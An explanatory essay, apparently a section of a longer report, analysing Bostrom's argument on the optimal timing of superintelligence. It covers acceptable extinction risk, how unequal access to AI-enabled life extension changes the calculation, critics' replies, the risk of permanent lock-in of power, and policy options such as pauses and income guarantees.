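The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to establish the study of extinction risk, so many readers were surprised when he argued for accepting a great deal of it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously.

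His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. With superintelligent medicine, their yearly risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country and stay there, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

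The condition holds for any risk below 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

Bostrom's calculation is "person-affecting", meaning that it counts only people who already exist. He also leaves out stranger considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

#### The cost of delay

People can wait to build superintelligence while safety improves, rather than build it today or never, but some of those now alive will die in the meantime. If AI medicine could have saved everyone, about 5 million people would die because of a month's delay.

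Bostrom calculates the best delay for different starting risks. The table shows his results for safety work that reduces the risk by 10% a year. The last column assumes that life after AI is twice as good, that people discount the future by 3% a year, and that extra years gradually lose value.

| Risk of extinction if launched now | Best delay, counting only years of life | Best delay with the added assumptions |
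|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 12.5 years |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk falls quickly, people need not wait long, and if it hardly falls at all, they gain little by waiting.

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI is built, because researchers can then test the real system. He therefore favours a "swift to harbor, slow to berth" approach, which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

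*why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that only short-term consequences are reasonably predictable, so governments should be very reluctant to impose large, concrete harms on people alive today for speculative benefits. But job losses are also short-term and concrete. In the earlier example of 100 workers, the workers lost four times as many working years in the fast transition as in the slow one. The argument therefore also counts against moving fast when doing so puts people out of work faster than they can find new jobs.

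#### Would the worst off gain from speed?

Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if AI goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. Many of them also would not live to see a later one. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that their shorter lives outweigh this, so poor people still have fewer years left on average.

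Bostrom considers several ways to decide who counts as worst off. On one view, a life is "full" at about 70 and further years add little. This would favour the young and justify much longer delays. Bostrom rejects it, arguing that people value late old age less because of illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to cure.

All of this assumes that the worst off would receive the benefits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that the citizens of leading countries and the people who build AI might gain more than others, but he leaves who benefits outside the paper's scope. One reader of the forum version asked why everyone should expect a longer life when perhaps only 3,000 billionaires would get one. In that extreme case, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours.

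A less extreme version gives each person a probability *s* of receiving life extension if AI goes well, and their usual 40 years otherwise. The condition becomes

(1 − *x*) × (1,400*s* + 40(1 − *s*)) > 40

| Chance of receiving life extension | Expected years left if AI goes well | Extinction risk at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,400 | 97% |
| 50% | 720 | 94% |
| 10% | 176 | 77% |
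| 1% | 54 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 41 | 3% |

This example is illustrative and does not forecast access. Bostrom's conclusion still holds under considerable inequality, because even a one-in-ten chance of 1,400 years is worth a lot. It is much harder to defend if access is rare.

The table also assumes that nobody knows in advance who will get treatment. If a tenth of people are sure of treatment and the rest are sure to go without, the average threshold is still 77%. Like mean income, that average hides how unevenly the gains are shared. Nine people in ten would bear the risk for no extra years, so their acceptable risk is zero unless AI improves their lives in some other way.

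Poor people are likely to have the lowest chance of access to the benefits of advanced AI, which weakens the claim that giving priority to the worst off favours developing it quickly. A sick woman in a rich country with public health care may have strong reason to want AI soon. A farmer whose government could not afford the treatments AI made possible has much less reason, even though he is worse off than she is.

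But late access is far better than none. If everyone received the treatment 20 years after a successful launch, then at Bostrom's assumed death rate about 60% of people now alive would survive to benefit, and the threshold would still be 95%. Many medicines start out expensive and become cheap once other companies can copy them. The main danger to Bostrom's argument is therefore permanent exclusion, which could happen if, for example, a treatment needed constant access to machines that a few people control.

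Wider access can also justify a delay. In five years, about 12% of the people now alive would die at the same death rate. Suppose the extinction risk is 20% whenever the launch happens, and a launch now would give 10% of people life extension. If governments used the five years to widen access to a little over 11%, average life expectancy would rise. If everyone would have received life extension anyway, the delay would only lead to more deaths. A prioritarian might demand a larger improvement in access, because many of those who died waiting would be old or sick.

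#### Critics and replies

Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers behind the idea of gradual disempowerment, objected on the forum that years and quality of life do not capture everything people want, since they may also want their children to have happy lives or the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, which favour delay in the case of children, but replied that people also care about their parents, which favours speed. He added that he would defend the person-affecting view only as one part of a more complicated view.

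Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments in practice do far more for current citizens than for people who might live in the distant future. This fairly describes government spending, but it does not show that governments or voters are indifferent to extinction.

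Another commenter tested how much the best delay depends on counting only people alive today. With a starting risk of 20% and safety improving by 10% a year, the best delay is eight months, which gives those people an expected 1,120 years of life. If they would give up a tenth of those years to protect future generations, the best delay rises to 11 years.

Other commenters raised the possibility that a few powerful people might use obedient AI to dominate everyone else, perhaps leaving them worse off than if they had died. Bostrom's calculation does not include this outcome. Including it would lower the acceptable risk for anyone who thinks it likely, though one reply pointed out that owners of capable machines would have no economic need for servants.

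In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He thinks AI companies should have the informed support of a solid majority of the world's population before they take the risk. The objection is strongest when the benefits are unequal. A patient can agree to surgery because she will gain if it succeeds, but with advanced AI, the people who decide may expect extra years of life while everyone else shares the danger.

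Bostrom has said that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable", because the simple model leaves out distribution and other important considerations. He also writes that his analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy. With these caveats, he answers critics who treat the 97% as a recommendation. But his later models, which treat risk and timing better, still assume that everyone gets the longer life, so the question of who would have access to it remains open.

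### How distributional risk compares with extinction

If extinction is likely enough, arguing over who gets the gains may seem a distraction. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction at more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts it at about 50% but gives no timeframe. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cover outcomes from extinction to an end to scarcity and call the probabilities of these outcomes highly uncertain.

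Jones's value of life can be used to roughly compare a loss of income with extinction for people alive today. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, permanently halving a person's income takes away about 12% of their well-being when γ is 1, 17% when it is 2 and 25% when it is 3. Extinction takes away all of it, so it is about nine, six or four times as bad for them. The pessimist's 30% chance of a halving is then as serious as a 3.5% to 7.5% risk of extinction, depending on γ.

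Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate should therefore worry more about extinction, while someone who puts that risk at 1% could reasonably worry more about distribution. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that doubts about extinction from AI would make other causes, such as poverty and global health, relatively more attractive. Priorities also depend on how much additional spending would reduce each risk. If another $1 billion would cut the risk of halved incomes by five percentage points when spent on distribution, but extinction risk by only a tenth of a point when spent on preventing extinction, spending it on distribution would do more for people alive today.

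#### Whether to put extinction first

The comparison changes if future generations count, since extinction would prevent them from living. In earlier work, Bostrom proposed a rule called Maxipok, under which people acting for the good of all should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Under this rule, a future in which most people are poorer than they could have been is still OK, unless the damage is both drastic and permanent.

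*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues against Maxipok. The rule makes sense if nearly every possible future is either extremely good or almost worthless, because avoiding the worthless ones is then all that matters. The paper considers several reasons to believe this, including the idea that any decent civilisation might eventually become nearly ideal. But a permanent dictator could learn what is right and not care. Different groups could also divide up future resources and use them well or badly, so the future's value could fall anywhere between the extremes.

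The paper gives the example of a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but make the future 5% less valuable by entrenching authoritarian control. If a good future is worth 100, refusing the government gives an expected value of 99 and accepting it gives 95. Someone following Maxipok would accept it anyway. The same arithmetic applies to a plan that makes AI slightly safer by giving a few people permanent control of it.

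#### Whether bad distributions last

An unequal distribution of the gains from AI can do damage comparable to a risk of extinction only if it lasts. Suppose it has a 10% chance of lasting forever and would make the future 5% less valuable if it did. The expected loss is 0.5% of the future's value, the same as from a 0.5% chance of extinction. If the inequality is certain to fade within a century, it hardly matters over millions of years, although it would still matter enormously to the people who lived through it.

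The decline of the landed aristocracy gives some reason to expect an unequal distribution of wealth to fade. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes two ways in which AI could make the inequality last. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because they can copy themselves exactly and check the copies against stored originals. And if people settle other star systems, the distances may make each system so easy to defend that whoever claims it first keeps it.

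Temporary power could also become permanent. A dictator who expects to rule for 10 years might use them to secure another 20, and gain control of AGI during that time. According to the paper, some values, institutions or distribution of resources are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. This estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, and the argument about star systems is speculative.

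Even a permanent gap might do limited harm if the owners were generous, and they might spend the rest of a vast fortune on good causes once they had everything they wanted for themselves. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that they might instead spend it on a mistaken ideology, or never have enough because each wants to be richer than the others. Permanent control over decisions is therefore more worrying than a permanent gap in income, because if other people keep some power, they can still correct a bad use of wealth.

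### Choices other than building or not building

Most of these calculations compare building AI with doing without it, but governments can also change the terms on which it is built. The table compares several options for a typical person with 40 years left, assuming AI has a 30% chance of halving their income and a 70% chance of raising it tenfold. Each figure is the guaranteed income, as a multiple of today's, that would be as good for that person as the option.

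| Option | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Build now without sharing rules | 4.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Build now with an unreliable income guarantee | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Wait ten years and halve the risk | 4.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Wait ten years without reducing the risk | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

The guarantee keeps people at today's income, but it works in only half of the futures where they need it. Paying for it reduces the good outcome from a tenfold rise to an eightfold one. Even so, it makes AI worth building for the most risk-averse person, who would otherwise refuse. A delay can also make AI worth building for that person, but only if people use the time to reduce the risk. The table leaves out extinction and better medicine, which could make waiting look much better or much worse.

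A badly designed pause could also worsen the distribution of gains. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security would push AI into the military, with less democratic oversight and a greater danger of concentrated power. He is more favourable to a pause by a company that is ahead of its rivals, because such a pause ends automatically when they catch up. However, the leading companies are only months apart, which may be long enough for some safety tests but not for parliaments to rewrite tax laws.

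Rules for sharing AI's gains can also delay them. Bostrom notes that taxes on data centres, or laws that make layoffs harder, would probably slow AI somewhat. An assessor should count that delay as a harm if it holds back medicine that would reach most people, and as a benefit if it gives workers time to adjust or makes AI safer.

Governments can also postpone irreversible decisions without postponing the technology or benefits such as new drugs. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that major treaties should expire unless countries renew them, and that countries should temporarily ban claims on resources in space. It also recommends spreading control of AGI so that no single country or company dominates.

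The best time to act is different for safety and for distribution. If Bostrom is right, a pause improves safety most once AGI exists and researchers can test it. But by then, most people may have lost their bargaining power. A government that takes both risks seriously could pass rules for sharing the gains while workers and voters still have that power, and save most of any delay it is willing to accept for just before full deployment.
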